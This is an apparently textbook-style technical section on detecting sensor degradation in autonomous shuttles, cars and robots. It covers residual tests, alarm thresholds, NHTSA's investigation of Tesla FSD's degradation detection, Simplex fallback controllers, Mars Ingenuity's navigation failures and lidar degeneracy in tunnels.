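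Error-correcting memory stores additional check bits with the data. A common scheme adds 8 bits to every 64, which lets the hardware correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. On some small computers, these check bits take up part of the ordinary memory and its bandwidth, so the time budget has to account for them. Software can add protection with less overhead by periodically computing a checksum of the model's parameters and reloading the model if the checksum is wrong. For a detector of BEVFusion's size, reading the parameters takes less than half a millisecond, so the shuttle could run this check several times a minute. Ranjbar and colleagues recommend spreading protection across hardware, system software and applications in this way, because guarding against every fault in a single layer takes too much power, space and time.

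## Detecting a degraded sensor in time

Even a fusion network that can work without lidar will not keep the shuttle safe if the planner continues at full speed after the lidar has failed. The system first has to recognise the failure. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether sensors and perception remain trustworthy. The detection delay is the time from the start of a failure until the system recognises it.

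How much delay is acceptable depends partly on how much road the shuttle has already checked. Suppose the lidar fails at night on an empty street. Just before the failure, the next 40 metres were clear. From then on the shuttle has only its camera, which detects pedestrians at 10 metres, too close to stop for them. If the monitor recognises the loss after D seconds and the shuttle then simply brakes to a halt, it travels

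$$8D + 8\times 0.2 + 12.8 = 8D + 14.4\ \text{metres}$$

because the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then need 12.8 metres. The shuttle stops within the clear 40 metres if D is at most 3.2 seconds. But a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 4.8 metres in that time, enough to get from the pavement to the middle of the road. Suppose the designers therefore set a target of one second.

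### Missing data and poor data

The simplest monitor is a timer. The shuttle's lidar completes a rotation every 50 milliseconds, so software can raise an alarm if nothing has arrived for 150 milliseconds, during which the shuttle travels 1.2 metres. With a shorter limit, ordinary operating system delays would cause false alarms. Numbering the messages reveals missing ones, and comparing each capture time with a separate clock reveals late data and jumps in the clock that timestamps the data. Identical pixel noise in successive images reveals a frozen camera.

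These checks almost never raise false alarms, but they don't test the content of the data. A camera with mud on its lens passes them because its images still arrive on time and correctly numbered.

Quality checks examine the content of the sensor data. For a camera, software can measure contrast, edge sharpness and the share of pixels saturated to white. For a lidar, it can count the echoes in each direction and look for a cloud of weak echoes within a few metres, which is typical of fog and spray.

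A limit on saturated pixels across the whole image can miss glare that hides a pedestrian. If a nuScenes-type camera covers 70° horizontally, a pedestrian 17 metres ahead fills about 114 by 34 pixels, or 0.27% of the image. Glare over that area alone would hide the pedestrian completely but would not trigger an alarm that allows 5% saturated pixels. The software should instead check the image in small tiles and apply stricter limits to those that show the road ahead.

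The limits also have to suit the scene. A white lorry at close range looks much like a washed-out image, and an open square returns few lidar echoes even in clear air. Some poor images are temporary, because wipers or exposure control soon correct them. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA counts a condition as reduced visibility only if the vehicle cannot clear it. A camera knocked 1° out of alignment still takes sharp, well-exposed images, so no measure of image quality will reveal the error.

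### Comparing a measurement with a prediction

The shuttle's tracking software predicts where each object should appear in the next frame. The difference between the measured and predicted positions is the residual, r. To judge whether it is suspiciously large, engineers compare it with the errors they expect from a healthy system:

$$d^2 = r^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} r$$

S is the covariance matrix, which describes how large the errors in r usually are in each direction and how they are related. Suppose a pedestrian appears 1.5 metres further ahead than predicted, with no sideways difference. If the standard deviation is 0.4 metres in both directions and the two errors are unrelated, then

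$$d^2=\begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.16 & 0\\ 0 & 0.16\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1.5\\ 0\end{pmatrix}=\frac{2.25}{0.16}=14.1$$

If the errors follow a bell curve, d² in two dimensions exceeds a threshold t with probability exp(−t/2), so 99% of healthy measurements fall below −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21. A healthy sensor would reach the value of 14.1 or higher only about once in 1,100 tests.

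The test depends on an accurate S. If the true standard deviation is 0.8 metres and the engineers assume 0.4, about 32% of healthy measurements exceed the threshold. If they assume 0.8 and the true value is 0.4, the same 1.5-metre error gives a d² of only 3.5 and passes. Because errors grow with distance and in rain, S has to change with the conditions.

Software can apply the same idea to the shuttle's own movement. If successive lidar scans suggest that the shuttle is standing still while its wheel sensors measure 8 metres per second, the lidar is probably frozen.

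Slowly growing errors can go undetected because each new measurement also updates the next prediction. If a fault shifts a stationary pedestrian's measured position by 1 centimetre per frame at 10 frames per second, the tracking software estimates that the pedestrian is walking at 0.1 metres per second. After 15 seconds the position is wrong by 1.5 metres, although no single residual (the difference between measurement and prediction) was large. Residuals also cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the sensors have never detected, because the software has no prediction for that pedestrian.

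### Comparing sensors with each other

A second sensor can reveal slow drift because its measurements do not depend on the first sensor's past readings. The residual is now the difference between the two measured positions. If the sensors' errors are independent, the residual's covariance S is the sum of their covariance matrices.

The camera is a poor check on the lidar's distance measurements but a good check on direction. Suppose the camera's position error has a standard deviation of 1 metre along the line of sight and 0.2 metres sideways, while the lidar's is 0.1 metres both ways. If they disagree by 1.5 metres in distance, the squared disagreement divided by the sum of the variances is 2.25/(1 + 0.01) = 2.2, which is unremarkable. The same disagreement sideways gives 2.25/(0.04 + 0.01) = 45, which almost certainly means that there is a fault or that the sensors measured different objects.

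A conflict between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. The difference between their measurements is the same whether the camera places a pedestrian 1.5 metres too far to the left or the lidar places her 1.5 metres too far to the right. A third measurement can help identify the faulty sensor. If the radar agrees with the lidar but not the camera, the camera is probably at fault. This inference fails if the lidar and radar share an error, for instance because a branch has bent the bracket that holds them both.

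Fog is harder to detect by comparing the positions that the sensors report. If it shortens the range of both the camera and the lidar to 12 metres and a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead, neither sensor reports her. Both object lists are empty, so the software finds no discrepancy.

The shuttle therefore needs to check both that its sensors agree and that they can still detect objects. Since it follows a fixed route, its map can store the positions of walls, kerbs and lamp posts. If the lidar detects a bollard at 15 metres but not the wall at 35, its range has probably fallen to between 15 and 35 metres. A parked lorry could also hide the wall, so the software should check several landmarks. It should also allow a safety margin, because a pedestrian in dark clothes reflects less light than a pale wall, so the lidar loses the pedestrian at a shorter distance.

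### Integrity monitoring from satellite navigation

Aircraft have long compared redundant measurements in a similar way. A satellite receiver has to work out four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error. Signals from four satellites are enough to calculate them, but four signals always fit some answer, so a faulty one goes unnoticed. A fifth satellite lets the receiver detect an inconsistency. With six, it can usually find a single faulty satellite by leaving out each in turn and checking whether the other five agree. Engineers call this method receiver autonomous integrity monitoring.

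Aviation engineers also calculate how large a position error could become without triggering an alarm. The true error has only a very small, specified probability of exceeding this bound, called the protection level, without a warning. Engineers compare the protection level with the alert limit, the largest error that the current manoeuvre can tolerate. If the protection level is higher, the crew must not rely on the system for that manoeuvre, even if no fault is apparent. Another requirement, the time to alert, limits how long a dangerous error may last before the warning.

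The residual test allows a rough version of this calculation for the shuttle. With a standard deviation of 0.4 metres and a threshold of 9.21, a constant error of 1.2 metres triggers the alarm in only about half of all frames, because random noise can partly cancel it. The error has to reach about 2.4 metres before a single test detects it 99.9% of the time. If faults of this size occur once in 10,000 hours, the probability that one occurs and is missed by the first test is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

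An undetected error of up to 2.4 metres is too large for the shuttle to pass a pedestrian with a metre to spare, even when every sensor appears healthy. The shuttle could leave more room, or its designers could improve the measurements. A measurement standard deviation of 0.15 metres would reduce the bound on the undetected error to 0.9 metres.

The method only partly transfers from satellite navigation to driving. A receiver has orbital data showing which satellites should be overhead, but the shuttle has no equivalent data on which pedestrians should be on the road. A protection level limits the error in a reported position, so it does not cover a person the sensors have missed. The simple version of the method also assumes one fault at a time and well-understood random errors, and neither assumption holds in fog.

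### Learned detectors of unfamiliar input

Engineers have to think of a failure before they can write a check for it. A learned detector can instead flag any input that differs from the training data. One common method applies the residual formula to the network's internal features:

$$d^2=(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)$$

Here f is the list of features for the current image, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features over the training images. This method takes little extra computation. Another method runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar input, but five networks need about five times the computation, which the shuttle cannot spare.

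A detector that flags unfamiliar input can raise an alarm over something harmless, such as a carnival float that looks unlike anything in the training data but is easy to avoid. A more serious problem is that it can miss harmful input that has become familiar. Training the fusion network on dimmed and overexposed images makes it more robust, but it also makes such images familiar. The detector may then raise no alarm in low sun, even though the camera still cannot detect a pedestrian far enough ahead.

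Developers can also train a classifier on images labelled as glare, fog or dust. It should recognise those conditions well but may miss smoke if the labels do not include it. A more useful label would record whether the perception system detected the people in the scene, because the planner's decisions depend on that.

When a condition is rare, most of even a good classifier's alarms can be false. Suppose glare affects one frame in 100, and the classifier flags 95% of frames with glare and 5% of those without. In 10,000 frames, it flags 95 with glare and 495 without, so 84% of its alarms are false.

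### False alarms against delay

At 10 frames a second, a monitor makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Even a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ per frame gives 3.6 false alarms an hour, or 36 in a ten-hour shift. If each one stopped the shuttle, passengers would complain and the operator would be tempted to switch the monitor off.

The usual remedy is to wait for confirmation. Requiring five consecutive alarms, 0.1 seconds apart, adds 0.4 seconds after the first alarm. That delay is 40% of the one-second target, and the shuttle travels another 3.2 metres during it.

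Designers can also set a lower threshold and require a shorter run of alarms. The table shows the results for the residual test with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, assuming that false alarms in different frames are independent.

| Threshold on d² | Error along one axis that reaches it | False alarms per hour, one frame | Two frames in a row | Three frames in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.21 | 1.21 m | 360 | 3.6 | 0.036 |
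| 18.4 | 1.72 m | 3.6 | 0.0004 | Practically none |

Requiring two frames in a row at the lower threshold gives the same 3.6 false alarms an hour as requiring one frame at the higher threshold. The two-frame rule catches smaller errors but takes 0.1 seconds longer.

False alarms in traffic are rarely independent. Spray from a passing lorry may cover the lens for half a second and trigger the monitor in every frame. If one in ten of the 3.6 false alarms an hour lasts that long, the five-frame rule still leaves 0.36 an hour, or about one every three hours. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would practically never happen.

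The 0.4 seconds is also the shortest possible wait, because it applies only if the monitor flags every frame after the failure begins. If each frame has only a 50% chance of being flagged, independent of the others, five consecutive alarms take 62 frames on average, or 6.2 seconds. The shuttle would travel about 50 metres in that time.

A running total can avoid this problem. The software adds d² minus an allowance, say 4, in each frame and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. It raises the alarm when the total passes 20. When two healthy sensors agree apart from random noise, d² averages 2, so the total usually stays near zero. A constant disagreement of 1.5 metres raises the average to 16, and the total typically passes 20 in the second frame. A disagreement of 0.8 metres raises the average to 6 and triggers the alarm in about a second, whereas five consecutive values above 9.21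 might never occur. If the errors are independent, these settings give roughly one false alarm an hour.

The best alarm rule also depends on the monitor. A lidar that has sent no data for 150 milliseconds needs no further confirmation, but a brief rise in an unfamiliarity score does. The vehicle can also match its response to the certainty of the alarm, slowing slightly for a doubtful one and stopping for a certain one.

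### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's FSD also depends on a runtime monitor, but its fallback is the driver. According to NHTSA, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It developed a "degradation detection system" for the change and installed it on new and existing cars through a software update. The system is supposed to detect when the camera images are no longer good enough and warn the driver.

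NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. By the time NHTSA closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

On the same day, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. The analysis focuses on whether FSD can detect degradation and alert the driver in time to respond. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

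In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, warnings came late or not at all. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes other crashes may have gone unreported, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its concerns extend to the updated version.

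In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA still calls the failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver an "alleged defect". Its observations about late warnings, however, are based on its review of the crashes. They do not establish that an earlier warning would have prevented any particular crash.

The July letter asks Tesla to break the delay down into its parts. For each condition that makes FSD hand over control, and for each level of severity, NHTSA wants four intervals:

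- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises the reduced visibility
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages

It also includes questions about which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how long before each crash the last visibility alert came. A driver needs far more warning than an automatic brake. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 37.5 + 44.6 = 82 metres to stop. For a stationary obstacle, the alert has to come at least 3.3 seconds before the car would reach it at that speed, and the monitor has to recognise the problem even earlier.

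Several of NHTSA's other questions concern the balance between false alarms and missed failures. The agency asks how many correct and incorrect decisions two versions of the monitor made, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and what thresholds they used. It asks whether changes that reduced needless braking in poor visibility also led the system to miss more real cases. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers may find a quieter alert less annoying but take longer to notice it.

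In the letter, the agency also demands the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that the document shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but the title is not enough to support that conclusion, and the article acknowledges that the document's contents are unknown.

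Tesla maintains that FSD requires the driver to pay attention and that ordinary radar made perception worse. During an April 2025 earnings call, it also described a breakthrough called "direct photon counting", which NHTSA summarises as a claim to eliminate degradation from glare. Using the camera's raw light measurements could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover saturated pixels. NHTSA has asked for the technical description and test results.

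Tesla's broader safety case rests on crash rates. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports the company's figures: one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged, one per 2.0 million miles for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on, and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. No independent body has audited these figures. Even if they are right, an average over all driving could hide a serious weakness in glare. FSD v15, which began reaching customers in November 2026, is supposed to handle safety-critical cases 25 times better, but Tesla has not explained what it measured or used for comparison.

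Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and needless braking. The answer about the four intervals was still due in August. Searches up to 4 December 2026 found no recall, closure of the case or published answer from Tesla, which can ask the agency to keep commercially sensitive material confidential. The length of each interval is therefore not public.

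## Choosing what the machine does after losing a sensor

Once the monitor detects a failure, the shuttle has to respond within seconds, so its designers need to choose the response in advance. The mildest response is to substitute another signal. If a wheel-speed sensor fails, software can calculate the speed from successive lidar scans and pass it on in the same format. A bigger change is to replace the estimator, the software that works out the vehicle's position, speed and orientation, with one that uses different sensors. After either change, the vehicle may be able to drive on as before.

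If the remaining sensors cannot support normal driving, the vehicle can continue in a degraded mode, with a lower speed or fewer permitted actions. It can also hand control to a person or try to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop in a safe place.

Handing control to a person takes time. If a remote operator needs 10 seconds to understand what is happening around the shuttle, then at 5 metres per second it travels 50 metres before the operator can help, five times its camera's range at night. The shuttle therefore has to slow down or stop by itself first. A driver on board has a similar problem, because a car at 25 metres per second covers 125 metres while its driver spends five seconds looking up and taking in the road. A person is more useful after the stop, when someone must decide whether the vehicle may move again.

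### Where stopping is safe

A warehouse robot can usually stop wherever it is, because the floor is flat, the traffic around it is slow, and the staff know how to walk round it or restart it. The exceptions, such as a robot that blocks a fire exit or holds a heavy load in the air, are few enough to list.

A drone can't safely switch off its motors in flight, because from a height of 10 metres it would hit the ground at √(2 × 9.81 × 10) = 14 metres per second, or 50 km/h. Hovering uses up the battery, and the drone drifts unless it can measure its own movement. To land, it must know its height and sideways speed, and to fly home it must know its position. The safest response therefore depends on which sensor has failed.

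A car that stops in its lane endangers the traffic behind it. Suppose it halts just past a bend on a fast road, and the next driver, travelling at 25 metres per second, sees it from 60 metres away. That driver needs the 82 metres calculated earlier to stop, and so hits the car at 17.6 metres per second (63 km/h). The car's minimal risk condition is a stop on the hard shoulder, so to stop safely it needs a degraded mode that can drive it there with whatever sensors still work.

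Stopping in the lane is less dangerous on the shuttle's streets, where a driver following at 30 km/h needs only about 17 metres to stop. It is acceptable there in an emergency, but it is still a poor choice at a junction or with passengers on board at night, when a bus stop may be only a few hundred metres away.

### The shuttle's speed with 10 metres of detection range

If the lidar fails at night, the camera detects pedestrians at 10 metres, but the shuttle needs 16.8 metres to stop from its top speed. Its designers can find a safe speed by setting the stopping distance equal to the detection range R and solving for v:

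$$vT+\frac{v^2}{2a}=R \quad\Rightarrow\quad v=-aT+\sqrt{a^2T^2+2aR}$$

With a delay T of 0.5 seconds and braking a of 2.5 metres per second squared, the result is

$$v=-1.25+\sqrt{1.56+50}=5.9\ \text{metres per second}$$

If an overheated computer has also raised the delay to 0.9 seconds, the limit falls to 5.2 metres per second. Both problems lower the limit, so the software has to track the current delay as well as which sensors work.

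These limits leave no margin and assume that the pedestrian crosses the road rather than walking towards the shuttle. A pedestrian approaching at 1.5 metres per second uses up part of the 10 metres, which lowers the limits to 4.6 and 3.8 metres per second. The designers might therefore permit 4.5 and 3.5 metres per second.

| Sensor state | Detection range | Delay | Limit from the formula | Permitted action |
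|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 40 m | 0.5 s | 12.9 m/s | Normal service at up to 8 m/s |
| Lidar alone | 30 m | 0.5 s | 11.1 m/s | Finish the trip at up to 8 m/s, then return for repair |
| Both, in fog | 12 m | 0.5 s | 6.6 m/s | Drive at up to 5 m/s to the next stop and wait |
| Camera alone | 10 m | 0.5 s | 5.9 m/s | Drive at up to 4.5 m/s to the next stop and wait |
| Camera alone, slow computer | 10 m | 0.9 s | 5.2 m/s | Drive at up to 3.5 m/s to the nearest safe place and wait |
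| Neither | None | – | 0 | Brake at once |

The table gives the camera 10 metres even by day, because the next bend may turn the shuttle into low sun. The shuttle may also drive only a short way on its camera alone, because it then has no spare sensor. At 4.5 metres per second, it reaches a stop 600 metres away in 2.2 minutes. If the camera fails once in 10,000 hours and its failures are unrelated to the lidar's, the probability that it fails on the way is about 4 in a million. Over a ten-hour shift, the probability would be 1 in 1,000.

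Slowing down also takes distance. If the monitor needs one second to detect the loss and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond, the shuttle travels 18 metres before it slows to 4.5 metres per second. That is within the 40 metres it had checked before the failure, although a pedestrian could still step into the road.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Software has to enforce such a table, but engineers cannot prove that the fusion network and planner always will, because both are too complex. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes Simplex, an architecture he pioneered that places a simple, well-understood controller behind the complex one. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Lecture slides on Sha's paper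 give the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight software has a sophisticated new primary controller and a secondary one based on the older 747.

A monitor lets the complex controller drive as long as that is justified, then passes control to the simple one. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the simple controller only has to maintain or recover safety. For the shuttle, it might just limit the speed and brake.

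The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. With 12 metres of clear road, the machine can brake in time from 6 metres per second, which takes 10.2 metres, but not from 8 metres per second. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover. If engineers can prove recovery only for a small region, the monitor has to intervene early and often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this problem for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by choosing among several simple controllers as the context changes. Their robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

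Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a version on a small rover that drove along a corridor. A neural network steered the rover, while the monitor and the simple controller ran on the same computer, isolated from the network's software. The monitor used lidar measurements of the distance ahead and to each side. As an obstacle came closer, the simple controller capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second and then at 1. If the obstacle reached the innermost zone, the controller stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

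The team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, which triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. In another test, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover swerved more than usual, but the speed caps took effect and it reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

Both tests concern a bad decision or a sudden obstacle, not a failed sensor. The monitor and the simple controller rely on the lidar alone, and the network also steers by the lidar's distances. A frozen lidar that kept reporting a clear corridor would mislead all three.

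Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, whose team includes Sha, apply the same architecture to perception. Their simple layer detects obstacles in lidar data with a conventional algorithm, whose limits engineers can derive from its geometry. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

$$y \ge kx+b$$

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.04 and b is 0.2 metres for the shuttle. The guarantee then covers a child 1 metre tall up to 20 metres away, which is enough for 8 metres per second. It covers a person who has fallen and rises only 50 centimetres above the road up to 7.5 metres away, which is enough for exactly 5 metres per second. The guaranteed range thus sets a provably safe speed, and the smallest obstacle that matters decides what it is.

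When the learned system missed an obstacle, the team's earlier design could only order a full stop. In the new design, the simple layer first sends the learned system the limit its plan broke and requests another plan. The simple layer takes over only if the second plan also fails the check. This should reduce unnecessary stops, which matters wherever stopping is dangerous.

The proof assumes that the simple layer is working within its stated limits. If the lidar fails, that assumption no longer holds, so the shuttle's simple controller needs a response that doesn't use lidar, such as braking on the stretch of road it has already checked.

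### One lost image on Mars

NASA's Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing less than two kilograms, flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024. It was too far away for anyone on Earth to take over during a flight, and it could not stop in mid-air and wait. Its failures illustrate several of these responses.

An inertial unit measured Ingenuity's acceleration and rotation, and the control system adjusted the rotors 500 times a second. Because inertial estimates drift, a downward-looking camera took 30 pictures a second to correct them. For each picture, software read the time stamp, predicted where rocks and sand ripples should appear at that moment, and compared the prediction with the picture. It used the difference to correct its estimates of position, velocity and tilt.

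On its sixth flight, in May 2021, Ingenuity was travelling at 4 metres per second, 10 metres above the ground. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, the system lost a single image after about 54 seconds. Losing that image did little harm, but every later image arrived with an inaccurate time stamp.

Suppose the timestamps were wrong by one frame, or 33 milliseconds. At 4 metres per second, the ground would appear 13 centimetres from its predicted position. If the helicopter was also rocking at 30° per second, its estimated tilt would be wrong by 1°, which would shift the ground's apparent position by another 17 centimetres. The software would treat these differences as errors in its estimates and adjust the estimates wrongly.

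The false tilt error changes sign when the helicopter rocks the other way, so the control system responds in alternating directions. Each response produces the movement that causes the next false error. Ingenuity swung by more than 20° and its power consumption spiked.

Ingenuity still landed within about 5 metres of its target, and Grip credits two design decisions. The engineers had given the control system a large stability margin, so it could tolerate considerable errors, including timing errors, before the oscillations grew out of control. They had also programmed it to ignore the camera during the final descent, to keep the motion estimates smooth near the ground. Once the false corrections from the camera stopped, Ingenuity levelled out and touched down at the intended speed. An inertial unit is accurate enough on its own for a few seconds. With the constant acceleration error of 0.05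 m/s² from the earlier example, its velocity estimate is off by only 15 centimetres per second after three seconds.

According to NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* (2021), the team suspected that capturing 13-megapixel colour pictures had overloaded the processor, which then dropped an image from the navigation camera. To reduce the load, they flew the next two flights in a degraded mode, without taking colour pictures. They then prepared an update to detect and correct time stamps that no longer matched their images, so that they could use the colour camera again.

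### A dead sensor and a patch prepared in advance

In 2022 another of Ingenuity's sensors, the inclinometer, failed, probably because of the extreme cold of the Martian winter nights. Its two accelerometers measured the direction of gravity before take-off, which the navigation software used to work out how far the helicopter was leaning on uneven ground. Ingenuity did not use the inclinometer in the air, but the software could not start properly without it.

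The inertial unit contained accelerometers, which could also measure gravity on the ground. NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction* describes a small piece of code that intercepted the meaningless data from the inclinometer and replaced it with data in the same format, calculated from the inertial unit. The rest of the navigation software needed no change. The team had written this patch before Ingenuity reached Mars, so they could begin sending it soon after they found the fault. They announced the failure on 6 June (*Mars helicopter Ingenuity has a dead sensor*, 2022). Ingenuity had made 28 flights by then and went on to make 44 more.

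The substitute was somewhat less accurate. Martian gravity is 3.71 m/s², so an accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s² makes the estimated lean wrong by 0.05/3.71 radians, or 0.8°. The team judged that the inertial unit's estimate would be good enough for take-off. The substitution works only on the ground, because in flight the accelerometers also measure rotor thrust. It also reduces redundancy, since a fault in the inertial unit would now spoil both the starting estimate and the flight.

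### The final flights

Ingenuity's camera was still working when its navigation system failed permanently. By late 2023 the helicopter had reached an area of smooth sand ripples. NASA's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* reports that the software had trouble tracking this terrain and that Flight 70 ended in a rough landing. The same problem triggered an emergency landing on Flight 71. According to SpaceNews, Ingenuity touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its engineers had designed it for.

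Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short hop to help the team locate the helicopter. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres and began its descent 19 seconds into the flight. At around 20 seconds, the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had lost contact. The investigators think it most likely that navigation errors caused a fast sideways landing on a slope, and that the sudden tilt snapped all four rotor blades.

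They are less sure about the last moments, because they had little flight data. SpaceNews reports that fatigue or unnoticed damage from Flight 71 may have contributed, and that the blades could have broken just before touchdown.

Switching off the camera, which had helped on Flight 6, would probably not have been enough here. Over 12 seconds without useful images, an acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² alone makes the velocity estimate wrong by 0.6 m/s, which is above the design limit of 0.5 m/s. A fallback also has to work without the function that has failed. The emergency landing on Flight 71 needed an accurate estimate of sideways speed to be safe, but poor tracking had made that estimate inaccurate. A second way to measure sideways speed would have helped. The investigators recommended better navigation over terrain with few features.

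### When a working lidar cannot fix the position

Lidar can also fail where the surroundings lack distinctive features. A robot finds its position by shifting and turning each new scan until it fits a map or an earlier scan. In a long, smooth tunnel, the scan fits equally well a metre further on. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) calls this problem, known as degeneracy, inevitable on lawns and in long tunnels.

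For each point i, the matching software measures the distance to the nearest surface in the map. It then minimises the sum of the squared distances. If nᵢ is the direction in which that surface faces, a small shift s away from the best fit increases the sum by

$$s^{\mathsf T}Hs,\qquad H=\sum_i n_i n_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Suppose a scan has 1,000 points, seen from above. The side walls account for 990, and 10 come from door frames that face along the tunnel. If the tunnel runs diagonally across the map, then

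$$H=\begin{pmatrix}500 & -490\\ -490 & 500\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of H measure how quickly the fit worsens in its strongest and weakest directions. They are 990 across the tunnel and 10 along it. A 10-centimetre shift across the tunnel therefore adds 9.9 to the sum, but the same shift along it adds only 0.1. This difference doesn't show in the two diagonal entries, which are equal and make the position seem equally certain along both map axes. Without the door frames, the smaller eigenvalue would be zero and the lidar could not fix the robot's position along the tunnel at all.

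The software can then discard the lidar's result only in the weak direction. If the lidar measures 10 centimetres forwards and 2 sideways, while the wheels measure 40 and 5, the software uses the 40 from the wheels and the 2 from the lidar. *MIL-LC* (2026) similarly gives magnetometer measurements more influence in the directions where the lidar is weak.

Real systems test three directions of movement and three of rotation. Some older methods compare only the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and according to *ALIVE-LIO* (2026) they cannot detect several weak directions at once. In an open field, for example, a robot can slide in two directions and turn without changing the fit. A later method, X-ICP, classifies each direction separately as having no, partial or full degeneracy.

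Deciding when an eigenvalue is too small is harder. *SA-LIVO* (2026) notes that many methods rely on thresholds that engineers set by hand. Noise can also make a tunnel look more informative than it is. If dust adds 100 stray points that seem to belong to surfaces facing along the tunnel, the smaller eigenvalue rises from 10 to 110. The ratio of the larger eigenvalue to the smaller then falls from 99 to 9, and the software may accept a position estimate based largely on the dust.

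In *LiLi*, Hulchuk, Bayer and Faigl (2026) use a more direct test. They push the fitted scan slightly out of place and run the matching again. If it returns to the same position, the surroundings determine its position there. If it settles somewhere else with an equally good fit, the software has found a weak direction. The method needs several matching runs per scan, and their system processes 10 scans a second, a rate they say may be too slow for fast vehicles.

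### Field results from tunnels, mines and smoke

Hulchuk and colleagues drove a wheeled robot through a curved 260-metre tunnel, using wheel measurements only in the directions where the lidar was weak. Without this handling, localisation failed as soon as the robot entered. On a single pass, the average position error was 0.29 metres with their test for weak directions and 0.37 metres with the eigenvalue test. On a 430-metre round trip, the eigenvalue test missed the problem at the cluttered entrance, and the software then built a corrupted map and lost track of the robot's position. The new method finished the same trip with an error of 0.54 metres. These results come from two runs in one tunnel, and the method may raise false alarms in highly repetitive places.

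In *FIRE-LIVWO*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a robot in a coal mine that had smoke in one tunnel and long, featureless walls in another. Their software calculates two scores. The first is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, which reached 114 in the featureless tunnel. When this ratio exceeds 40, the software adds the wheel measurements. The second score estimates from the camera image how much light gets through the smoke, and it fell to 0.02 where the smoke was thickest. When this score is below 0.4, the software reduces the camera's influence and adds radar, which penetrates smoke and measures the robot's speed.

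| System | Sensors besides the inertial unit | Average position error |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Lidar, camera, radar, wheels | 5.7 m |
| Without wheels | Lidar, camera, radar | 15.4 m |
| Without radar | Lidar, camera, wheels | Failed |
| Without either | Lidar, camera | 24.0 m |
| GaRLIO | Lidar, radar | 17.2 m |
| R3LIVE | Lidar, camera | 31.6 m |
| 4DRadarSLAM | Radar | 45.5 m |
| FAST-LIVO2 | Lidar, camera | Failed |

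The full system was the most accurate, but Hu and colleagues did not run a version that used all the sensors all the time, so the test does not show how much the switching contributed. The version without radar failed, while the one without radar or wheel sensors finished, so an extra sensor does not always help. The threshold of 40 may be hard to reuse elsewhere, since the ratio was already 35 to 37 in a part of the mine with plenty of features.

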